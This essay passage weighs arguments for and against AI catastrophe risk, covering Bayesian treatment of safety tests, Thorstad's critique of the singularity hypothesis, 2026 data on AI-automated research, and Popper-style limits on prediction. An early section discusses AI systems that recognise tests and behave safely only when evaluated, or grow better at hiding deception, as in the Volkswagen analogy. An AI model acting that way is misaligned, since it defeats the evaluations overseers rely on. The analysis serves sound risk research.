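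Danaher, a legal scholar who sympathises with people worried about AI, saw that the comparison could support two opposite conclusions, and he didn't choose between them. The first is that Bostrom's warning is absurd. If an AI's good behaviour is no evidence that it is safe, then Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, may already be a superintelligence waiting to act. Danaher likened this suspicion to Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove there will be another, which is correct but which everyone sensibly ignores. The second conclusion is that the suspicion is justified and we should stop AI research altogether.

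Suppose 200 of 1,000 new systems are dangerous, so the probability of danger before any test is 20 per cent. Safe systems pass the test 99 per cent of the time, so 792 of the 800 pass. If dangerous systems pass 90 per cent of the time, 180 of them also pass, and the chance that a system which passed is dangerous is 180 out of 972, or 18.5 per cent. If dangerous systems pass only 30 per cent of the time, 60 of them pass, and that chance is 60 out of 852, or 7.0 per cent.

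| Dangerous systems that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 71.4% |
| 99% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

If dangerous systems pass the test as often as safe ones, the test is useless, and a pass doesn't change the probability that a system is dangerous. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that Watson was secretly a superintelligence has no reason to raise that estimate just because its performance on a quiz show proves little. We can therefore accept Bostrom's warning without suspecting every machine or abandoning AI research. Whether to abandon research depends on how likely danger was to begin with, which a useless test can't show.

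The table also shows that if failing a test would raise the probability of danger, passing it must lower that probability, even if only slightly. A risk researcher who treats every failure as a warning and every pass as meaningless miscalculates the probability and makes the theory unfalsifiable.

How much more testing helps depends on whether the tests are independent. If a dangerous system had a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten tests, independently of the others, ten passes would bring the probability of danger down to 8.8 per cent. But a system that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others, in which case later passes add almost no evidence beyond the first.

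The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 is a closer match for this problem than Hume's sunrise, because nothing has a motive to make the sun look reliable. The company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced the pollution in the exhaust during them. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars weren't intelligent, and the deceit was the company's, but they ran cleanly only when tested. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving, when the software didn't detect a test.

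Bostrom's theory should also predict that systems will probably be bad at deceiving people before they become good at it, so people may catch the early attempts. If models kept growing more capable and nobody ever caught one in a clumsy deception, that would be evidence against his theory. Danaher notes that Bostrom thinks this clumsy stage could be very short. If clumsy attempts continued for a long time and then stopped, we couldn't tell from the models' behaviour alone whether they had become safer or better at hiding.

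### Are believers in the singularity fideists?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) argued in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that everyone who expects a singularity is a fideist, meaning someone who believes something on faith, without support from reasoning or observation. They start from a class of events that are weighty (they would change how reasonable people think and act), unseen (they involve beings that nobody can yet see) and temporally removed (they lie outside the recent past and the near future). Their standard examples are the miracles of the Christian creeds, such as the Resurrection. They don't call the singularity supernatural, and they allow it as long as a century to arrive.

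On their account, believers in an event like this fall into three groups. Rationalists have a valid deductive argument in which every premise is at least probable. Empiricists rely on direct perception of the event or being, perhaps with some deduction added. Everyone else is a fideist, and each of their arguments has at least one premise that is no more likely than not.

Bringsjord and colleagues then looked for a rationalist case in Good's reasoning, as the philosopher David Chalmers restated it in 2010. The argument has three premises: there will be human-level AI; if there is, there will be AI above that level; and if there is AI above that level, there will be superintelligence. The conclusion that there will be superintelligence follows logically, so the argument is only as strong as its premises. Bringsjord and colleagues said these couldn't be certain, or even beyond reasonable doubt,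 because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can match.

Bringsjord and colleagues also thought that the visible limits of AI in 2012 made the first premise improbable. In conversation, they wrote, a bright toddler made "a mockery" of any machine. No program could read a description of a simple mathematical function and write code to compute it, a task set in introductory programming classes. They admitted that this wasn't much of an argument, and added a more principled one. People can't reasonably call superhuman AI probable, they argued, unless they can explain how it would differ from human intelligence, and Bringsjord and colleagues had found no such explanation in the believers' writing.

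Both of their observations are now out of date. Chatbots discuss subjects that no toddler can, and language models easily write beginners' programs. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the idea of a singularity, wrote in a reply printed with the chapter that the programming task sounded feasible even in 2012. He also explained the missing difference, arguing that a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, but ran much faster than a person thinks, would already be superhuman in a weak sense.

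The verdict on the first premise no longer holds, because people have built things that Bringsjord and Bringsjord had treated as a test. In a 2011 abstract for the same paper, they had even said that the toddler's superiority counted against the singularity, which it could do only if observation were relevant. The other two premises have gained much less support, since a model can write excellent code without being able to design a better model.

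The charge of fideism had problems even in 2012. Nobody can perceive an event that hasn't happened, so empiricism can't justify any long-range forecast, including forecasts of sea levels in 2100. That leaves deduction, which Vinge thought was of little use outside mathematics. The framework also handles probability badly. Suppose each of the three premises has a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. All of them count as probable, so the framework counts belief in the conclusion as justified, although its probability is only 21.6 per cent.

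Under the framework, someone who believes the singularity will happen is a fideist if each of the three premises is exactly as likely as not. But the conclusion then has a probability of 12.5 per cent, and someone who reports that figure doesn't believe that the singularity will happen. Many risk researchers are in this position. They think that it might happen, which doesn't require faith.

A commenter in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, made a simpler objection. If you set out to debunk people's arguments for the singularity, you can hardly say that they believe in it without arguments. Someone with a bad argument is mistaken, which is different from having faith. The charge of faith does fit a person who is certain of the singularity and can't say why.

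### When it matters where a belief came from

Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir was using an old comparison when he spoke of a "doomsday cult" in September 2026. Critics have joked about the "rapture of the nerds" for years, and scholars of religion have made the case more carefully. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the belief that people will upload their minds into transcendently intelligent computers to the apocalyptic ideas of Judaism and Christianity. Geraci and Robinson say that popular writers such as Ray Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their claims from texts like the Book of Revelation. Singler finds religious stories and images returning in openly atheist communities that look down on religion.

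These claims about history may well be right, but they don't show that the beliefs are false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation coming from every part of the sky, which fitted Lemaître's picture much better than Hoyle's, regardless of what either man believed about God.

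The origin of a belief matters more when there is little other evidence for it. If a man believes his train will crash only because he dreamed it, we can ignore his belief, because dreams don't depend on the condition of railway lines. Most estimates of the probability of extinction are partly hunches, so it is fair to ask what shaped them. The origin of a belief also matters when people cite the number of believers as evidence. Agreement among a thousand engineers is much weaker evidence if they grew up on the same films and read the same book than if they worked through the premises separately. Geraci notes that different attitudes to robots and AI are common in Japan. If belief in the danger depended more on culture than on knowledge of the technology, we would have reason to give such agreement less weight.

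The comparison with religion also applies to AI optimists. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* finds an old pattern of prophecy both in people who dread superintelligence and in people who want to hasten it. Geraci's main examples are hopes of transcendence rather than fears of extinction. If religious origins were enough to discredit a forecast, they would discredit the forecasts of investors who expect AI to bring abundance as well as those of researchers who expect it to bring disaster.

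Barnett and colleagues use the comparison with religion differently, to criticize how Yudkowsky and Soares argue. They call the pair's method theological because it relies on untestable theories about ultra-powerful beings, long chains of abstract reasoning, and parables in place of definitions. This criticism doesn't depend on whether the Book of Revelation influenced the two men. They could answer it by defining their terms and saying which results from existing models would lower their confidence.

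Sceptics' expectations have sources too. The Mechanize essay bases its confidence in gradual improvement on the history of cars, aeroplanes and electricity, all of which became much safer as engineers learned from accidents. That history is better evidence than a prophecy, but those technologies couldn't detect when they were being tested, and AI systems may be able to.

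## How much evidence does the claim of runaway self-improvement need?

One can doubt the singularity hypothesis without thinking it is meaningless or a faith. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, treats it as a forecast about growth and examines the support its best-known defenders have offered. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts that runaway improvement would follow, and he thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect it.

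### The growth that Thorstad doubts

In Thorstad's version of the hypothesis, general intelligence grows, and its growth must keep accelerating until human destiny depends on machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). David Chalmers, whose 2010 restatement of Good's argument is one of Thorstad's two main targets, described a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

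Something that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, and something that doubles every two years takes twenty. Both grow exponentially, which means the yearly percentage gain stays the same. Most defenders of runaway self-improvement have in mind hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage gain itself keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a particular date. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

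Curves like this have misled people before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the world now has a little over 8 billion people.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI would keep accelerating. One is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easiest ones first. For example, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

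He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process infinitely fast but can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Physical limits and cost are also obstacles, since the transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms across and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Finally, he argues that intelligence improves far more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

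Some readers think Thorstad's definition requires too much. In the comments on *Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that condenses his paper, one reader asked why the growth has to be sustained, when a few days of it might leave people no longer in control. A reply compared fast growth that soon fades to population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. That is a fair defence of the definition, but the risk argument requires only a system that could defeat human opposition, and this may take a much smaller increase in intelligence than the one from a mouse to a person.

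### How extraordinary is the claim?

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan about extraordinary claims famous. Thorstad gives it a definite meaning. An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, which is the probability it deserves before we consider the evidence in question. Probability theory then tells us how far the evidence should move us:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

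The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the prior probability is 1 per cent, evidence with a ratio of 10 raises it to about 9 per cent, and evidence with a ratio of 100 raises it to about 50 per cent. If the prior is one in a million, evidence with a ratio of 100 raises it only to about one in ten thousand.

Extraordinary evidence can look ordinary. In 1767 the philosopher Richard Price, answering Hume's essay on miracles, observed that people believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result, however long the odds were against that result. The report is strong evidence because a newspaper that got the number wrong would hardly ever have printed that particular number. Nobody has evidence nearly that strong for an intelligence explosion, so the prior makes a large difference.

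Thorstad's prior is low because he considers sustained growth of this kind very unusual. The commenter who praised his discussion of bottlenecks replied that it isn't unusual in the long run of economic history. The world economy once took many centuries to double, and now it doubles in about twenty-five years. David Roodman, in a 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC and found that growth had been roughly hyperbolic. His curve reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman didn't expect infinite output, but anyone who thinks the pattern will roughly continue has little reason to call explosive growth extraordinary.

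The pattern may already have ended, since the world economy grew faster in the 1960s than it has in recent decades. The figures for ancient times are also largely guesses. Whether the pattern could resume depends on what caused it. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that a larger population had more ideas, which allowed the world to feed even more people. That loop broke when people became richer and had fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company with more money can run more copies of an AI researcher. That possibility is a good reason not to set the prior extremely low, though it assumes that the copies would be good at research. The commenter also accepted that explosive growth in the economy wouldn't by itself imply explosive growth in intelligence.

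Reasonable people can therefore start with very different probabilities and still disagree about the conclusion when they agree about the strength of the evidence. If one person begins at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 takes them to about 3 per cent and 43 per cent.

A skeptic can also easily count the same doubt twice. If their prior is low because ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks are common, they can't use those facts to lower the probability again. Thorstad's list works best if the prior reflects only how rarely anything has grown in this way.

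### When ideas get harder to find

Whether progress runs away depends on a race between research effort and the difficulty of research. Economists often describe it with an equation like this one, in which *A* is AI capability, *L* is research effort and *k* is a constant:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*).

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. The exponent *b* measures how much harder progress becomes as people use up the easy ideas. While humans do the research, *L* depends on how many researchers there are. Once AI does the research, *L* may rise with *A*. If we simply set *L* equal to *A*, the equation becomes

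growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*).

Growth accelerates if *a* is greater than *b* and slows down if *a* is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if *a* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times as long | equally long | 1.41 times as long |
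| Third doubling | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 1 year | 23 years |
| All ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, because *b* is greater than zero, but in the first column capability still becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. Thorstad had written on his blog that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace will steadily slow. The commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow, because research effort may grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad avoids the mistake in the published paper, where he offers diminishing returns as only one of several reasons for doubt.

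In one of Thorstad's examples, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to maintain that pace rose eighteenfold. Over about 21 doublings, that is about 14 per cent more effort per doubling, so *b* in the equation is only about a fifth of *a*. If chips had designed their own successors, and each doubling had added more than 14 per cent to the research effort, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

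Thorstad's last reason answers this, because doubling the number of transistors may add much less than 14 per cent to a machine's ability to do research. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves.

However, the result for chess and Go depends on the scale. Both use Elo ratings, in which each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much research a better machine could do, which is the quantity the equation requires.

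### Chalmers on Turing, Bostrom on Moore's law

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers defended Good's argument with the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

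Thorstad objects that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. He also objects that it relies on confusing intelligence with skill at designing machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer.

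Both objections are right. A single case, chosen from the most favourable moment, is very weak evidence that returns will stay high rather than soon fall. But in his reply to critics, Chalmers described his article as an argument for taking the possibility of a singularity seriously, which requires much less evidence than showing that one is likely.

Bostrom offered more detail. He divided the problem into optimisation power, which is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance, which is how much of that effort each unit of improvement requires:

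rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling a system's intelligence halves the effort needed to add the next unit.

Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance weak. Engineers could improve the first computer emulation of a human brain, give a system more to read or run it on better hardware, but none of this implies that improvement would continue indefinitely. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, or that a system might start improving itself rapidly once its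 general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad says that these suggestions merely restate the hope that the hypothesis is true. His criticism seems fair, because describing how something could happen doesn't provide evidence that it will.

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's history is less successful. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had doubled capacity every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per *unit*, and the eighteenfold increase is in the effort per *doubling*. A doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom was wrong about constant effort, but for hardware, correcting this only raises *b* from zero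 to about a fifth of *a*. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence lags behind hardware, and the evidence on that depends so much on the choice of scale that it is hard to say who is right.

### What the equation leaves out

The least secure step in the model is setting *L* equal to *A*. If research effort instead grows only as *A*^*c*, growth accelerates only if *a* × *c* is greater than *b*. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, growth slows down if *c* is below 0.5.

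The value of *c* depends partly on whether a thousand copies of an AI researcher are worth a thousand researchers. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini imagined duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. He argued that her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that hired ordinary engineers would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. A critic answered that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement. The critic may well be right about very large numbers of copies, but a few dozen would probably be worth almost as much as the same number of good engineers.

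Research also requires computers to run experiments, and the equation has no term for them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), worked out how much this matters. If extra thinking can easily replace experiments, an explosion still requires *a* to exceed *b*. If it can't, a growing number of AI researchers must wait for the same machines. Improving software alone then produces an explosion only if *b* is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier, and in that case a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion too. They tried to measure which situation AI research is in, but their results were inconclusive.

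People can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case where some research tasks still require humans. In that model, the pace eventually depends on the slower of two processes, the growth of effective computing power and the decline in the share of tasks that only people can do.

The values of *a* and *b* can also change. Some parts of AI development have little room for improvement. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its efficiency in that respect can at most double. Progress might accelerate while AI works through problems like this and then stall on the others. However, the equation leaves out money. A better model earns more, and its maker buys more chips to help train the next one. This can speed up progress even if better software alone would not, though building chip factories and power stations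 takes years.

### A weaker hypothesis

Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, replied to Thorstad and other critics in the paper *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which makes the demanding growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks, from a weak one, which requires a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and that the case for it is much stronger. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a dangerous jump in capability over a short time credible.

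The weak version must be at least as probable as the strong one, because the strong version implies it. It is also compatible with much of Thorstad's case. If research ran ten times faster before meeting a bottleneck, ten years of progress would fit into one, which might be enough to overwhelm the people trying to keep AI safe. But the risk argument still requires a lot of progress, because if the burst ended just above human ability, there would be little support for the sixth premise, that such a system could defeat every attempt to stop it.

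Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also offer evidence for strong growth, relying on estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues of the returns to research in several areas of software. An estimate above 1 means that growth would accelerate if AI took over the research. One of the 90 per cent confidence intervals runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so those data are compatible with growth accelerating or not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the same study inconclusive but concludes that developers should be prepared for an acceleration.

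These estimates count against the claim that the hypothesis has no empirical support, but they don't show that the hypothesis is true. This is partly because they come from research by people on fairly narrow kinds of software, and nobody knows whether the returns would be similar for AI systems working on AI.

### What companies reported in 2026

By 2026 some of the data were about AI doing AI research, but most of these data came from the companies that sell AI. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share was 26 per cent for August, up from less than 1 per cent for February, as rated by Anthropic's own models.

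If the figure is roughly right, it is strong evidence for the first premise of the risk argument, that AI will become able to do AI research. It is much weaker evidence for the second. After AI takes over the research, progress could run away, or it could slow because *b* is greater than *a*. Both futures include a month in which AI leads 26 per cent of the work, so observing that month hardly favours either.

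The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic also published in September, reports no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This too is the company's own assessment, but it is consistent with the index. Even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as we would expect from Thorstad's argument.

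Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep final rise came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find the tools worth using, or at least that the company allows the spending, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

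Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful work, but it requires no new ideas.

METR ran a test closer to discovery, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement had taken a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and budgets of up to $10,000, which would have paid for about a 4 per cent gain from human experts. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. AI models have since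 improved, and the contest is much smaller than the projects inside AI companies, so we can't infer from this result what the best systems can now do on those projects.

Many researchers think that AI agents mostly pick the low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) takes the metaphor literally and compares an agent to a robot that helps in an orchard. A robot that can reach only the lower branches saves a lot of work at first, then leaves the high apples to people. Impressive early gains could therefore come from robots that will soon run out of apples they can reach or from robots that are growing taller. To tell which, we would have to know whether the agents were solving problems they previously couldn't solve.

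### Nine per cent against fifteen

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), is the best attempt so far to put these pieces together. It models when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. The model multiplies three quantities: the effect of research effort on algorithms, the effect of better algorithms on AI, and the effect of better AI on research effort. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

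They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculated that the product reaches 1 if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point since the arrival of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. So the loop isn't strong enough yet, but they think it has been getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

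A loop below the threshold can still make progress substantially faster than it would be without AI's help, but progress wouldn't run away. On these figures, the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs to reach the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, an improvement then leads to a second one 60 per cent as large, then a third 36 per cent as large as the first, and so on. The total approaches 2.5 times the original improvement.

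Cunningham and colleagues describe the 9 per cent figure as rough, and it depends on people's impressions of their own productivity. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools are much better now, but people may still be bad at judging how much difference they make. METR (2026) similarly found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. If engineers still overestimate how much AI speeds them up, the loop is further from the threshold than it appears.

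In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd compared benchmarks, revenue and the price of computing power, and reached much the same view. He thought AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

The model also allows for an explosion that is less dangerous than it sounds. AI might become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, a task where a computer can check the answer, but improve much less at persuading people or running a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It would satisfy much of the second premise but leave the sixth in doubt.

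None of this evidence is nearly as strong as Thorstad asks for. But it is better than what he found in Chalmers and Bostrom, because the claim now has a threshold and a measurement to compare with it. If the figure rose from 9 to 20 per cent and independent researchers confirmed it, Thorstad would have much less reason to call the evidence thin. If it stayed at 9 per cent while models continued to improve, people who expect runaway self-improvement would have to explain why.

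Outsiders can't make that measurement alone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much of the real work AI has taken over. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish without revealing much: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

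## What counts as evidence about a technology that does not exist yet?

Even if AI companies published everything they know about the pace of their own research, we would have data only about existing systems, and the risk argument is mostly about later ones. Some philosophers think no data would let us predict what those systems will do, because their behavior depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

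### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to predict the future from laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out its five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
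2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

The argument depends on its second step, which Popper defended by saying that if we knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow, they would have nothing left to discover. He admitted that this was not a proof. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* reports that he later published a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

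McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon run short of food. Malthus couldn't know what later farmers would learn about raising yields.

The physicist David Deutsch uses the argument against forecasts of existential risk. He told Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that someone predicting energy production in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could be a source of energy. If that person had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, they might have predicted that people would burn much less coal and oil after 1950, and that the climate would not warm. They would still have been wrong, because they couldn't have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

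Deutsch reserves the word "prediction" for conclusions that follow from a good explanation, and calls the rest prophecy. We can predict how often asteroids from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, because we understand their orbits. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. When Walker asked about Ord, Deutsch said we should "absolutely not" use such figures to set priorities. The blogger Noah Zender quotes him as saying that no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect.

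### Predicting a solution without having it

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then we have none of it. Similarly, students don't know the answers to questions they can't answer, but a professor can't conclude from this that his exam contains any such questions. The essay accepts, based on experience, that the future will probably bring much that nobody expects, but this is weaker than the logical proof Popper claimed.

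A simpler reply is that we can sometimes predict that people will solve a problem without knowing the solution. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" on cities. Wells had read about radium, but nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, and his bombs worked nothing like real ones. However, he had also written about a substance that blocks gravity, which nobody has found, so one good guess by a novelist doesn't show that this kind of prediction is reliable.

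A beginner can reliably predict that a grandmaster will beat him without foreseeing a single move. A drug company can't know what a trial will find, but it knows that roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials in the United States wins approval. That rate gives it a reasonable probability for an outcome that depends on new knowledge, so Deutsch's ban on such probabilities is too broad. But the beginner and the company both rely on a long record of similar cases, which nobody has for superhuman AI.

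In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani argues that some of Popper's admirers apply his argument too widely. He contrasts two forecasts by the economist Javier Milei, who became president of Argentina in 2023. Milei predicted that inflation could reach 150 per cent if the government lifted its currency controls without a strong boost to confidence. Observers can check whether that condition was met and, if so, whether inflation reached that level. Milei also predicted that technological progress would lead to an economic singularity, without saying when. Only this second forecast is of the kind that Popper ruled out.

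Deutsch allows a weaker kind of claim. When Walker reminded him that he had once written about people achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, he said that this would be prophecy if he had meant it as a forecast. He could properly say that no known law of nature limits the human lifespan. By the same standard, we can say that no known law of nature prevents an AI catastrophe. The conclusion of the risk argument is little more than that, but a percentage with a date attached is a much stronger claim.

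Popper's argument applies equally to reassuring forecasts. If nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can predict that engineers will learn to control superhuman systems in time. Deutsch says that only rapid growth of knowledge can rescue a civilisation. This may be true, but it is also a general claim about the effects of discoveries nobody has made.

### Eight failed apocalypses

The drug company's figure comes from a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequencies we use to estimate the probability of a new one. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, suggests one for AI: earlier predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. After the First World War, people feared ever deadlier weapons, then nuclear explosions, then lasting radioactive fallout, then nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the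 sun. Others feared overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or a planet too hot to live on. That makes eight widespread fears, and civilisation still exists. Landau-Taylor says people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened within 20 or 30 years.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for turning such a record into a probability. Suppose every case has the same unknown chance *p* of ending in catastrophe, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *n* cases without a catastrophe, we weight each value of *p* by (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability that it would have produced such a record. The average value of *p* is then

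1 / (*n* + 2).

After eight failed predictions, the chance that the next one comes true is one in ten. Hinton called that figure not unreasonable for AI, though Landau-Taylor presumably had a different one in mind.

The answer changes with how we count the cases. Palladium also mentions five less popular fears, such as self-replicating nanomachines, and adding them lowers the chance to 7 per cent. If we instead group the original eight by cause, into conventional weapons, nuclear weapons and industry, we have three cases and the chance is 20 per cent. The three nuclear predictions arguably don't belong on the list, because they are about what would happen in a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Removing them from the original eight makes the chance 14 per cent.

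We can also count years instead of predictions. After *n* years without extinction, Laplace's assumptions give a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen in the next *m* years.

| Years counted | Number without extinction | Chance of extinction in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 67% |
| Since the first nuclear weapons in 1945 | 81 | 11% |
| Since *Homo sapiens* appeared | about 300,000 | 0.003% |

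The first row is not credible because, with so few cases, the answer comes mostly from the assumption that every value of *p* is equally likely. That assumption gives a 50 per cent chance of extinction in the first year before we have counted anything. The last row is reasonable for dangers that have existed for 300,000 years, such as asteroids, but we can learn little from it about new ones.

An even more pessimistic reference class is the species that could create explanations. Deutsch told Walker that there have been perhaps six or eight, including ours, and that all the others are extinct. If there were seven others, the general form of Laplace's rule, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *k* catastrophes in *n* cases, gives us an 89 per cent chance of extinction, over an unspecified period. Deutsch instead concluded that a little more knowledge would have saved the others.

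To choose among these classes, we need a theory of what makes AI dangerous or harmless, and the two sides disagree about that. Landau-Taylor accepts that we have to judge each prediction on its technical merits. His essay is more convincing about why people believe such predictions than about whether they are true. If the public has wanted stories of technological doom since 1918, the popularity of the latest one is poor evidence that it is true.

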